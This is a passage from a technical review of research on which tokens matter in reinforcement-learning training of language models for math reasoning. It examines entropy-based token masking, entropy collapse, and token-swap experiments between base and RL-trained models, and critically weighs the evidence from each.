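A model trained on only the 20% most uncertain tokens can learn as much as one trained on all tokens, but this doesn't show that those tokens are special, because a random 20% does nearly as well. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Qwen3-8B-Base reached an average accuracy of 42.6% when trained on a random 20% of tokens, compared with 43.6% when trained on all of them. The gradient from a random subset points in the same direction as the full gradient on average and only adds noise. Evidence that uncertain tokens are special therefore has to come from runs in which they do better than a random subset.

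In the same paper's second set-up, they did so only in part:

| Tokens used | Average of four benchmarks | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 71.8 | 5.8 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 | 70.9 | 8.1 |
| High entropy only | 34.4 | 74.4 | 1.8 |

The high-entropy run led on MATH and came last on the AIME, where Wang and colleagues had found the largest gains.

In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added the 80/20 rule to GRPO on three smaller and older models, with responses of at most 4,096 tokens. Average accuracy on recent AIME and AMC competitions fell from 12.2% to 11.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 18.5% to 17.9% for the 3B model, but rose from 29.1% to 29.9% for the 7B model. Only the largest model improved, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that larger models benefit more, but every difference is below one point and comes from a single seed.

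### The same rule with different cuts

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed controls. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 400 steps, each with 128 questions and 16 responses per question, and averaged the accuracy of the last three checkpoints.

Their own method, CreditFilter, replaces the hard mask with a gradual weight, $2^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the token's entropy rank within its response, from 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least. The weight halves with every 10% of tokens down the ranking in correct responses ($\lambda=0.10$) and every 14% in wrong ones ($\lambda=0.14$). In correct responses it never falls below 0.1. CreditFilter also shrinks the update from correct responses to questions the model mostly solves ("damping"), and it returns to equal weights when entropy across the batch is high.

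| Run | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% of the whole batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| 80/20 mask, original script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter, random ranking | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter, reversed ranking | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
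| CreditFilter, ranking across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Damping only, equal token weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

The 20% rule scored below DAPO on all three tests when it used one entropy cutoff for the whole batch. Giving each response its own cutoff raised its scores by 8 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues' released script also shares a cutoff across responses, but it sets one for every 32 responses and recomputes entropies at every update. That version beat DAPO on both AIME sets, so the failure of the batch-wide cutoff is evidence about only one implementation of a shared cutoff.

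Reversing the ranking, so that the most certain tokens got the most weight, reduced entropy to 0.01 nats and lowered scores by 16 to 18 points relative to CreditFilter. A random ranking lowered scores by 3 to 8 points.

All of these ablations are single runs. Only three configurations have repeats, in which Zhao and colleagues changed the order of the training questions:

| Configuration, three seeds | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
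|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 83.0, 85.8, 66.0 | 24.4, 25.6, 16.3 | 17.7, 19.2, 13.1 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6, 83.1, 87.2 | 33.8, 27.8, 36.0 | 27.7, 21.7, 27.9 |
| CreditFilter with a hard top-20% cut in each response | 85.4, 72.2, 87.7 | 38.0, 29.0, 37.2 | 28.0, 23.2, 27.2 |

On average, CreditFilter beats DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH-500 and by 10.5 and 9.1 points on the two AIME sets. All six runs that favor each response's own uncertain tokens beat all three DAPO runs on both AIME sets, which is the most solid result here. On MATH-500, DAPO scores higher with one of the three seeds.

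The single runs can also be judged against the spread between seeds. The batch-wide 20% rule scores within DAPO's range on every test, so its apparent harm may be due to chance. The per-response cut scores above DAPO's range on both AIME sets. The reversed ranking scores far below every CreditFilter run. The random ranking, however, is within CreditFilter's range on MATH-500, level with its worst run on the 2025 AIME, and only two points below its worst run on the 2024 AIME.

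Random weights leave the average direction of the update almost unchanged, so the random-ranking run should score about the same as the run with damping and equal weights. Instead, it scored 8 to 14 points higher. Either the added noise helped, which would be surprising, or chance alone can make single runs differ that much.

Favoring uncertain tokens may partly make up for a weak training recipe, since a better-tuned DAPO run reaches similar accuracy without it. Zhao and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' ordinary DAPO run, on the same base model and questions, reached 89.2% on MATH-500 and 33.3% and 25.4% on the two AIME sets. CreditFilter's three-seed averages are 86.0%, 32.6% and 25.8%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the schedules and evaluation rules differ and the older figures come from the best checkpoint.

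### Does the mask preserve exploration?

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. During RLVR, a model often becomes nearly certain at almost every position, which researchers call entropy collapse. Its attempts at a question then become alike, leaving few differences to learn from.

Ganqu Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 open models from four families. After the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. A summary of the work in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source training library, gives the fitted relation between average entropy $H$ and performance $R$:

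$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

With positive $a$ and $b$, performance rises as entropy falls and cannot exceed $b-a$, its value at zero entropy.

Entropy falls during training because a token's probability and its advantage have a positive covariance. If a position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats. Rewarding the likely token until its probability reaches 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while rewarding the unlikely one until it reaches 0.2 raises the entropy to 0.50. The first case happens more often because successful responses consist mostly of likely tokens. Restricting the updates of tokens with high covariance kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's plateau and raised a 32B model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2%.

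A mask that drops near-certain tokens should slow the collapse for the same reason. In Wang and colleagues' runs, training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy kept entropy higher than training on the top 50%, all tokens or the bottom 80%. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on four groups of tokens to find which ones cause the collapse: high- or low-entropy tokens, from correct or wrong responses. Training on low-entropy tokens from correct responses made entropy collapse. That run needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy on the 2024 AIME as the run on high-entropy tokens from correct responses, and it solved fewer problems within 32 attempts.

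But higher average entropy does not reliably mean better results. CreditFilter was more accurate than Zhao and colleagues' DAPO run, though its entropy mostly stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 nats while DAPO's was above 3 after step 263. Training on the top 10% also lowered entropy in Wang and colleagues' runs, with little loss of accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that they rank differently by accuracy than by entropy. One method brought entropy close to zero early on, and its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for DAPO.

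Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that clipping updates with a negative advantage raises entropy, while clipping those with a positive advantage lowers it. Researchers could therefore match a masked run's entropy in an unmasked run by adjusting only the clipping range. If exploration fully explained the benefit of masking, the unmasked run should do equally well, but none of these studies made the comparison.

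### Noise, length and the balance between responses

A mask might also help by removing noise, because the update at a near-certain token is mostly noise even if the token is just as consequential as an uncertain one. Suppose the success probability is 0.5 and two possible tokens have success probabilities that differ by 0.4. The average update to each token's score is its probability times its advantage, and the signal is the squared length of this update. The noise is the reward variance times the fork probability. At an even split, the signal is 0.02 and the noise is 0.125. At a split of 0.99 to 0.01, the signal is about 0.00003 and the noise is 0.005, so the noise has shrunk by a factor of 25 and the signal by $25^2$.

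However, the top-20% mask reduces the total noise only modestly. Estimates based on Zhao and colleagues' fork probabilities put the reduction at 25% to 41%, provided that updates at different positions are uncorrelated. Increasing the batch size by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 would have the same effect. A random 20% mask multiplies the noise by about five, yet in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* it lowered the score by only one point, so the noise that the top-20% mask removes was hardly the main obstacle there.

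Response length explains more of the gain. On the 2024 AIME, CreditFilter's model wrote an average of 7,028 tokens before first stating its answer, compared with 1,969 for DAPO's. When Zhao and colleagues cut all responses off at about 4,000 tokens, CreditFilter trailed DAPO by 16.8% to 24.2%. With a cutoff of 8,000 tokens, CreditFilter led by 28.6% to 24.3%, so its advantage on the AIME depends on having room for longer reasoning.

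Generating more tokens is not enough by itself to produce these gains. A majority vote over three DAPO responses used more tokens than one CreditFilter response but scored 26.4%, compared with CreditFilter's 33.8%. With the mask, Wang and colleagues' 8B model generated 37% more tokens and gained half a point, while their 32B model generated 24% more and gained four points. Longer responses also provide more training data. When each method had trained on about 4.2 billion tokens, CreditFilter led DAPO by 4.3 and 4.6 points on the two AIME sets, roughly half its lead after the same number of training steps.

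Zhao and colleagues suggest that responses get longer because the tokens that close the reasoning and state the answer have low entropy, so masking them removes the pressure to finish. With the 20% cut in each response, the model reached the length limit without answering in 25.5% of its attempts at the 2024 AIME, compared with 4.6% for DAPO and 4.0% for CreditFilter, which retains a small update on the certain tokens of correct responses. Low-entropy tokens therefore seem to teach the model when to stop.

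A batch-wide mask also changes how much the model learns from each response. Suppose a batch holds a confident correct response of 2,000 tokens and an uncertain wrong one of 8,000. The most uncertain 20% of the batch is 2,000 tokens, and they may all come from the wrong response, leaving the model to learn nothing from the correct one. Selecting the top 20% within each response would keep 400 tokens from the correct response and 1,600 from the wrong one. Masking across the batch therefore tends to shift training toward penalizing wrong responses, which preserved entropy in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*.

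This shift of credit between responses could have contributed to Wang and colleagues' gains. It looks harmful in Zhao and colleagues' runs, where CreditFilter scored 5 to 8 points lower when it ranked across the batch, but these are also single runs. A per-response cut doesn't move credit between responses, so its good results on the AIME show that a mask can help without this shift.

### Other ways to choose the tokens

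Entropy ignores which token the model actually drew. Lv and colleagues combine the two in a relative surprisal index:

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t=1+\frac{\ln p(x_t)}{H_t}$$

The index averages zero over possible draws. When two tokens are equally likely, each has an index of 0. When their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the likely token has an index of 0.82 and the unlikely one −81. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper bound of 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the model. The lower bound excludes the rare draws that supply nearly all of the squared gradient at positions where the model is nearly certain.

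This filter raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO and made responses 10% to 23% shorter, so a token filter can improve accuracy without lengthening responses. For the 3B model, removing only the predictable tokens left accuracy at 18.5%, the same as GRPO. Removing only the very surprising tokens gave 19.1%, and removing both gave 21.8%. The gains of 2.1 to 3.3 points came from using the best of three upper bounds for each model. With the other two, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

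Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text, and it selects quite different tokens than next-token entropy does. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* reports a correlation of only −0.19 between the two. Training on the 20% of tokens with the widest attention failed in five of eight runs. Training on the 20% with the narrowest attention was stable but gave a lower average score than training on all tokens. Gradually shifting the emphasis from narrow-attention to wide-attention tokens raised the average from 34.4% to between 37.2% and 37.4%, depending on the network layer where attention was measured. The reverse order gave almost the same average, 36.9%, but scored only 3.8% on the AIME, compared with 9.8% for the narrow-to-wide order.

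Other methods adjust the advantage instead of filtering tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy term to it. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* proposes strengthening the advantage at high-entropy tokens and weakening it at low-entropy ones. The sign of the advantage stays the same, so the reward still determines whether a token becomes more or less likely.

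Weighting schemes based on entropy, surprisal and attention emphasize different tokens, yet each has outperformed equal weighting in some experiment. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the tokens a scheme emphasizes are the ones the answer depends on.

### Why a mask does not count decisions

A masking experiment can show whether updates from a group of tokens are enough for a model to learn. The bottom-80% run and the reversed ranking are good evidence that a model needs some uncertain tokens in its training, but neither shows which ones. The top 20% includes the choice of a method, a digit, or "so" over "thus", and the mask gives all three the same advantage.

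Masking a token doesn't keep the model's behavior fixed there either, because all positions share the same parameters and an update at an uncertain position changes probabilities everywhere. Zhao and colleagues measured this by training for five more steps from several checkpoints. CreditFilter gives more than half of its total weight to the top 20% of tokens, but most of the resulting change in the model's probabilities occurred at other tokens. The top 20% accounted for only 24% to 36% of the change, compared with 29% to 37% when all tokens had equal weight.

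Counting decisions would require selecting tokens by their effect on the answer, then training on fewer and fewer of them until learning fails. Wang and colleagues tested shares only as small as 10%, which is about 1,000 tokens in a 10,000-token response. That many tokens could include nearly all the consequential choices whether a response contained six or six hundred, and the training curves might look the same in both cases.

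## Changed choices: where the trained model departs from the base model

A mask controls which tokens contribute to training, but the update still changes the model at every position. Researchers can avoid this problem by swapping tokens between the base model and the finished model that reinforcement learning (RL) produced from it. One model generates the response, and a rule selects the positions where the other, given the same preceding text, supplies the next token instead. When the base model generates the response, the swaps measure how much of the gain from RL can be recovered by changing tokens at a few positions. In a reverse swap, the base model supplies tokens in the RL-trained model's response, which measures how much of the gain is lost.

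### Most probabilities barely change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it. One came from DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, from GRPO, which keeps the policy closer to the base model. The researchers took responses that the trained models had written to AIME problems and calculated both models' next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, at each position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

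$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions is zero when the distributions are identical and 0.693 when they share no token. On the 2024 AIME, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

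Some of these zeros result from the sampling settings. Meng and colleagues used top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.7, so if both models give the same word a probability above 0.7, only that word remains and the divergence is zero. Training could have raised the word's probability from 0.75 to 0.99 without affecting the measure. But the changes were also sparse when they estimated the full distributions, so the cutoff is not the main explanation for the sparsity.

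When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 solutions from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its probabilities changed at many more positions than with RLVR. A likely reason is that RLVR trains the model on text it already tends to write, while imitation trains it on text in another model's style.

Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely in the base model. The RL-trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave this token a probability below 0.01 in about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

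SimpleRL mainly changed the base model's choices at positions where it was uncertain. DAPO also reversed some of the base model's confident choices. DAPO's wider clipping range probably contributes to these reversals, because a 7B model trained with an upper range of 0.28 had more of them than one trained with 0.2. A filter that keeps only the base model's uncertain positions would therefore exclude some of the choices that DAPO changes.

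Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a tighter link between uncertainty and change. In 2,048 tokens written by Qwen3-14B, the rank correlation between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability was 0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since the log-probability of a token with probability 0.999 can rise by only about 0.001. But it could have fallen much further, so reversals of confident choices must have been rare in this small sample.

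### How many swaps restore the gain

In Meng and colleagues' swapping experiments, the first model writes the response, but the second model samples the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold set separately for each comparison. After a fixed number of these swaps, the first model finishes the response alone. Each model pair wrote 32 responses per problem, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

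| Benchmark | Model that writes | Model that steps in | Interventions per response | Tokens actually changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 75 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 51 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 410 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 258 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
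| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 26 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 53 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 326 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 261 | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → below 4.5% |

There are fewer changed tokens than interventions because the two models often draw the same token. On the 2024 AIME, about 38 changed tokens per response restored the SimpleRL gain, and about 280 restored the much larger DAPO gain. Reverse swaps removed the gain with similarly small shares of the tokens. The 2024 AIME counts and percentages imply that the base model's responses were roughly 1,000 tokens long with SimpleRL interventions and 3,600 with DAPO interventions. For the reverse swaps, the implied lengths are about 600 tokens for SimpleRL and 1,700 for DAPO.

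Accuracy rose smoothly as the researchers allowed more swaps, and fell smoothly in the reverse direction. They conclude that the gains come from many decision points along a response. But each curve is an average over hundreds of responses, so it could also be smooth if a single swap in each response determined whether the answer was correct. If that swap were equally likely to be any of the 38, average accuracy would still rise in a straight line from the first swap to the last.

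### "Alright" and the choices after it

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler rule that needs no threshold. They call a position a disagreement position if the base model and the RL-trained model have different most likely next tokens. At these positions, they use the RL-trained model's most likely token. At all other positions, they sample from the base model at temperature 0.6. The main comparison is between Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with 16 responses per problem.

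| Condition | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own favorite at disagreement positions | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-trained model's favorite at all disagreement positions | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

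Borrowing about 4% of the tokens from the RL-trained model, or roughly 250 per response, recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, the same rule recovered 106.6% (95.2% to 120.4%). It recovered 89% for the pair based on Qwen3-8B and 87% for the pair based on Llama-3.2-3B. The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote between them. Its average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504.

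All 1,920 of these responses began with "Alright", because the RL-trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". The base model's most likely first token was usually "To" or "Assistant". Forcing "Alright" as the first word and having the base model generate the rest recovered 35% of the gain.

The 35% figure is rough because it corresponds to 3.2 percentage points, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated evaluations. Adding "I" to the opening also halved the effect, although the RL-trained model normally writes "I" there too.

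An opening can matter more on easier problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested this on MATH-500 by starting each response with the opening that RL favors. Before any RL, this opening gave Olmo-3-7B about the same accuracy as 100 steps of RL, and Qwen3-14B about the same as 50 steps. That was most of the gain from a 300-step run, and further training with the opening fixed added little. The opening seems to cue a kind of text that the base model learned to write in pretraining.

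"Alright" raises the average success probability by about 0.03, roughly a third of the gain from training. Searches for pivotal tokens usually require a change of 0.1 or 0.2, so they would miss a token with an effect this small. The effect of "Alright" on individual problems may be larger.

The swaps after the opening added another 5.2 points (3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Each swap stops the base model from sampling at random and also gives it the RL-trained model's token. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and used the base model's own most likely token at disagreement positions. This added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit depends on which token the RL-trained model chooses.

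They also tried to produce the benefit with fixed rules for inserting "Wait", but the word is evidently useful only in the right places. The RL-trained model writes it 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times, so one rule forced it whenever the base model was about to start a new heading after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five candidates, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

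One problem in the set asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The equation factors into two lines, one with 51 solutions and the other with 67. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one swapped response, the RL-trained model supplied 84 of the 2,085 tokens, and one of them appears to have been decisive. The response had added the two counts to get 118, and the base model's most likely next token would have opened a new section. The RL-trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The response then checked for overlap, found that both lines contain (0, 0), and gave the correct answer, 117.

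The same word does not always help. In one geometry problem, the response relied on the assumption that the diagonals of a rhombus lie on the coordinate axes. A borrowed "Wait" led to valid doubts about this assumption, but the response still used it and gave a wrong answer.

### A swap test that cannot fail

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, describe the effect of RL as "sparse policy selection", meaning that the model can already produce the right paths and is trained to choose them at a few uncertain points. They compared four pairs of models on MATH-500, each a base model and its RL-trained version. The most likely token differed between the two models at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy at those positions was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The RL-trained model's most likely token at those positions was almost always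 among the base model's top five.

The study's main causal test is a greedy oracle. The base model generates its most probable token at each position, unless the RL-trained model's most probable token is different, in which case the oracle uses that token instead. This reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly for all four pairs of models.

The procedure had to reproduce the RL-trained model's greedy response token for token. At the first position, the response gets that model's most probable token, either because both models rank it first or because the rule inserts it. Both models then have the same input at the second position, where the same argument applies, and so on to the end. The match would also be perfect for two models that disagreed at every position, as long as they shared a vocabulary. It is therefore no evidence that the few disagreements are important, and the only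 informative result is that there are so few of them.

As a control, Akgül and colleagues replaced the tokens where the trained and base models differed with random picks from the base model's top 20 candidates, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. This control is weak evidence because many of those 20 tokens are poor continuations, so random picks could lower accuracy even at unimportant positions. Zhang and colleagues' control, which uses the base model's most likely token, is more informative.

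Zhang and colleagues' main result follows less automatically from the setup than the oracle's result does, because their base model still samples tokens where both models have the same most likely token. But a temperature of 0.6 raises that token's probability from, say, 90% to 97.5%, so their swapped responses also stay fairly close to what the RL-trained model would produce if it always output its most likely token.

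Akgül and colleagues' entropy-gated test is more informative. The RL-trained model supplies the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagree. The test could have failed because it leaves disagreements at lower entropy uncorrected. It matched the RL-trained model on one 7B pair, came close on another, and substantially improved the base model in the other two cases, while intervening at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. It must have changed fewer tokens than that, since the two models sometimes favor the same token.

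For these models on MATH-500, most of the useful disagreements occur where the base model is quite uncertain. The test shows that entropy can locate these positions, but the RL-trained model still chooses the token at each one.

### Training at uncertain positions without new responses

Akgül and colleagues then tried to learn the right tokens without an RL-trained model. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, works in four steps:

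1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 problems. The researchers keep 50 problems that it solves in some attempts but not in others, which leaves 1,000 solutions.
2. Each solution gets an advantage $A$, calculated with GRPO's formula.
3. Positions with an entropy above a chosen threshold, typically the top few percent, form the set of decision points $\mathcal D$.
4. One pass of training minimizes

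$$\mathcal L=-\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in\mathcal D}\big[A\ln\pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)\big]+0.2\operatorname*{mean}_{t\notin\mathcal D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The first term raises the probability of uncertain tokens in correct solutions and lowers it in wrong ones. The second keeps the model close to the base model everywhere else. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model.

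The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the cost of training in parentheses. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero are publicly available RL-trained models, and some of their costs are estimates.

| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
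| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

The gradient of the first term in Akgül and colleagues' method is the policy gradient with GRPO's advantages, restricted to high-entropy tokens, although they call the method RL-free. Unlike GRPO, the method does not repeatedly generate new responses as the model improves. The result is good evidence that one low-compute round of this training can achieve a lot on these benchmarks.

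It is weaker evidence that the decision points are special. The researchers found good results over a broad range of entropy thresholds, but they did not report a run that applied the first term to all tokens or to a random few percent. In the masking experiments, a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as all of them.

Akgül and colleagues' claim to match full RL also depends on how they tested the RL-trained models. They measured 6.7% on the 2024 AIME for SimpleRL's 32B model and 11.7% for their own model. Meng and colleagues measured 25.5% for what appears to be the same SimpleRL model, and DAPO reached 50% from the same base model. A few dollars of training at uncertain positions has therefore not reproduced what longer RL achieves on hard problems.

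### Entropy compared with other ways to choose positions

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested which rule restores the gain with the fewest swaps. The base model draws a token, and the rule determines whether the RL-trained model draws a replacement. One rule uses the base model's entropy, and another uses the average KL divergence between the two models. The third uses the signed difference in log-probability for the token $x_t$ that the base model has just drawn:

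$$\Delta_t=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(x_t\mid s_t)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(x_t\mid s_t)$$

A strongly negative value means training made the token less likely, so the rule replaces it. On the 2024 AIME, all three rules reached the RL-trained model's accuracy after replacing between 5% and 30% of the tokens, depending on the rule and the pair of models. The log-probability difference needed the fewest replacements, about 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy. Replacing random tokens raised accuracy much more slowly.

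To see why the rules differ, suppose both models give "so" and "thus" 50% each. The entropy rule replaces the token although training has not changed the probabilities, while the other two rules keep it. At another position, the base model gives "check" 60% and "conclude" 40%, and the RL-trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence rule may replace the token whichever word the base model draws. The log-probability rule replaces it only if the base model draws "conclude", where $\Delta=\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx-1.39$.

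In this example, the log-probability rule also produces "check" more often than the RL-trained model does. The response contains "check" whenever the base model draws it and in 90% of the remaining cases, for a total of 96%. Part of the rule's efficiency may therefore come from exaggerating what training changed, so its low count is not simply a more accurate count of the important positions.

Entropy is still good at finding the positions where training changed the probabilities most. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between their two models. When a random marked position was paired with a random unmarked one, the marked position had higher entropy about 95% of the time. But a classifier that combined entropy with five other features of the base model's output flagged many unmarked positions too. It caught 90% of the marked positions, but only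 54% to 62% of the positions it flagged were marked. Most changed positions therefore have high entropy, but so do many unchanged ones, which is consistent with entropy ranking last in the comparison.

### Few decisions, or two similar models?

The swap experiments may show that only a few decisions in a response matter and that RL corrects them. They may instead show that RL changes the model only slightly, so copying the few differences is enough to turn one model into the other.

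Meng and colleagues' own mathematics supports the second reading. Let $P_{\mathrm{mix}}$ be the distribution of whole responses with swaps, and $P_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the distribution of the RL-trained model's responses. When the base model writes, the divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{RL}})=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{mix}}\Big[\sum_{t\text{ not handed over}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

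Positions handed to the RL-trained model add nothing to the sum, because that model already generates the next token there. As the threshold falls, the sum shrinks toward zero and the mixture becomes the RL-trained model. Accuracy must therefore reach the RL level eventually, whatever role the disputed tokens play. The experiment is informative because it shows how few positions need to be handed over.

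Sparse disagreement is also not specific to RL. Two language models apparently agree on most tokens even if they differ greatly in ability. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng et al., 2026) paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, which has 13 times as many parameters. The two models disagreed strongly at only about 8% of positions, mostly early in the response. When the larger model supplied single tokens at those positions, the smaller one recovered most of the larger model's performance and did better than its own post-trained version.

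Shen and colleagues also found that these disagreements tend to occur where the base model is uncertain, but their measure makes some overlap inevitable. They measured disagreement with cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the base model's entropy. A position where the base model is uncertain therefore gets a high disagreement score even if the two models assign identical probabilities.

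Two models that usually choose the same token can still write completely different solutions. If they write the same token 96% of the time, the chance that they agree on 250 tokens in a row is $0.96^{250}$, or about 1 in 27,000. A large gain in accuracy therefore does not require the few tokens where they differ to be unusually important.

There can be fewer swaps than consequential choices. In the problem about integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, the model had to choose between "4", "5" and "3", and the answer depended on its choice. If training left those probabilities unchanged, no rule based on differences between the models would count that position. The count can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 swaps in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters changed ordinary words, as in paraphrases, and another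 12% changed mathematical formatting. Only 2.2% changed a number, and 2.1% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

The results that favor the first reading come from incomplete sets of swaps. Swaps in the opening alone recovered about a third of the gain on the AIME, and the entropy-gated test left many disagreements in place. To find out how many swaps a response needs, researchers would have to remove them selectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest a test that would keep only the swaps that insert words such as "Wait" and compare them with a rule that inserts those words equally often.

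The two models also differ at positions that the borrowing rule does not change. Given 256 attempts per problem, the base model with tokens borrowed from the RL-trained model solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model (a difference of 0.8 to 11.0 points) and 61.6% for the base model alone. Borrowing tokens therefore brought most of the gain in accuracy with less loss of variety than in the RL-trained model.

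### Words that look interchangeable

Meng and colleagues found that the base model's substitutes were usually plausible and often meant the same as the original, yet accuracy fell steadily as the swaps accumulated, undoing the gain. They conclude that a model's reasoning is sensitive to choices between words that a human reader would consider interchangeable.

Their experiment cannot establish this by itself, because the rule reverts all large differences together. A response that loses 20 harmless words and one necessary "Wait" will fail because the "Wait" is missing. Zhang and colleagues' swaps have the same limitation, since replacing "perhaps" with "maybe" could contribute to the gain or merely accompany the swaps that do.

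"Alright" is better evidence, since the researchers inserted it by itself. It contains no mathematics or plan, but it raised accuracy on the AIME by 3.2 points. A model continues text in the style of what it has already written, and some styles in its training data accompany more careful reasoning than others. Words such as "we" or "maybe" could have a similar but smaller effect.

Such effects would be almost impossible to measure one at a time. If the 5.2 points from the later swaps were spread evenly over about 250 tokens, each swap would raise the success probability by about 0.0002. At a success probability of 0.15, it would take more than six million rollouts on each side of the token just to bring the standard error down to that size. A few decisive swaps could also produce the 5.2 points, but neither examining what the words mean nor running a practical number of rollouts can rule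 out hundreds of tiny contributions.

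## Temporal abstraction: when many tokens count as one decision

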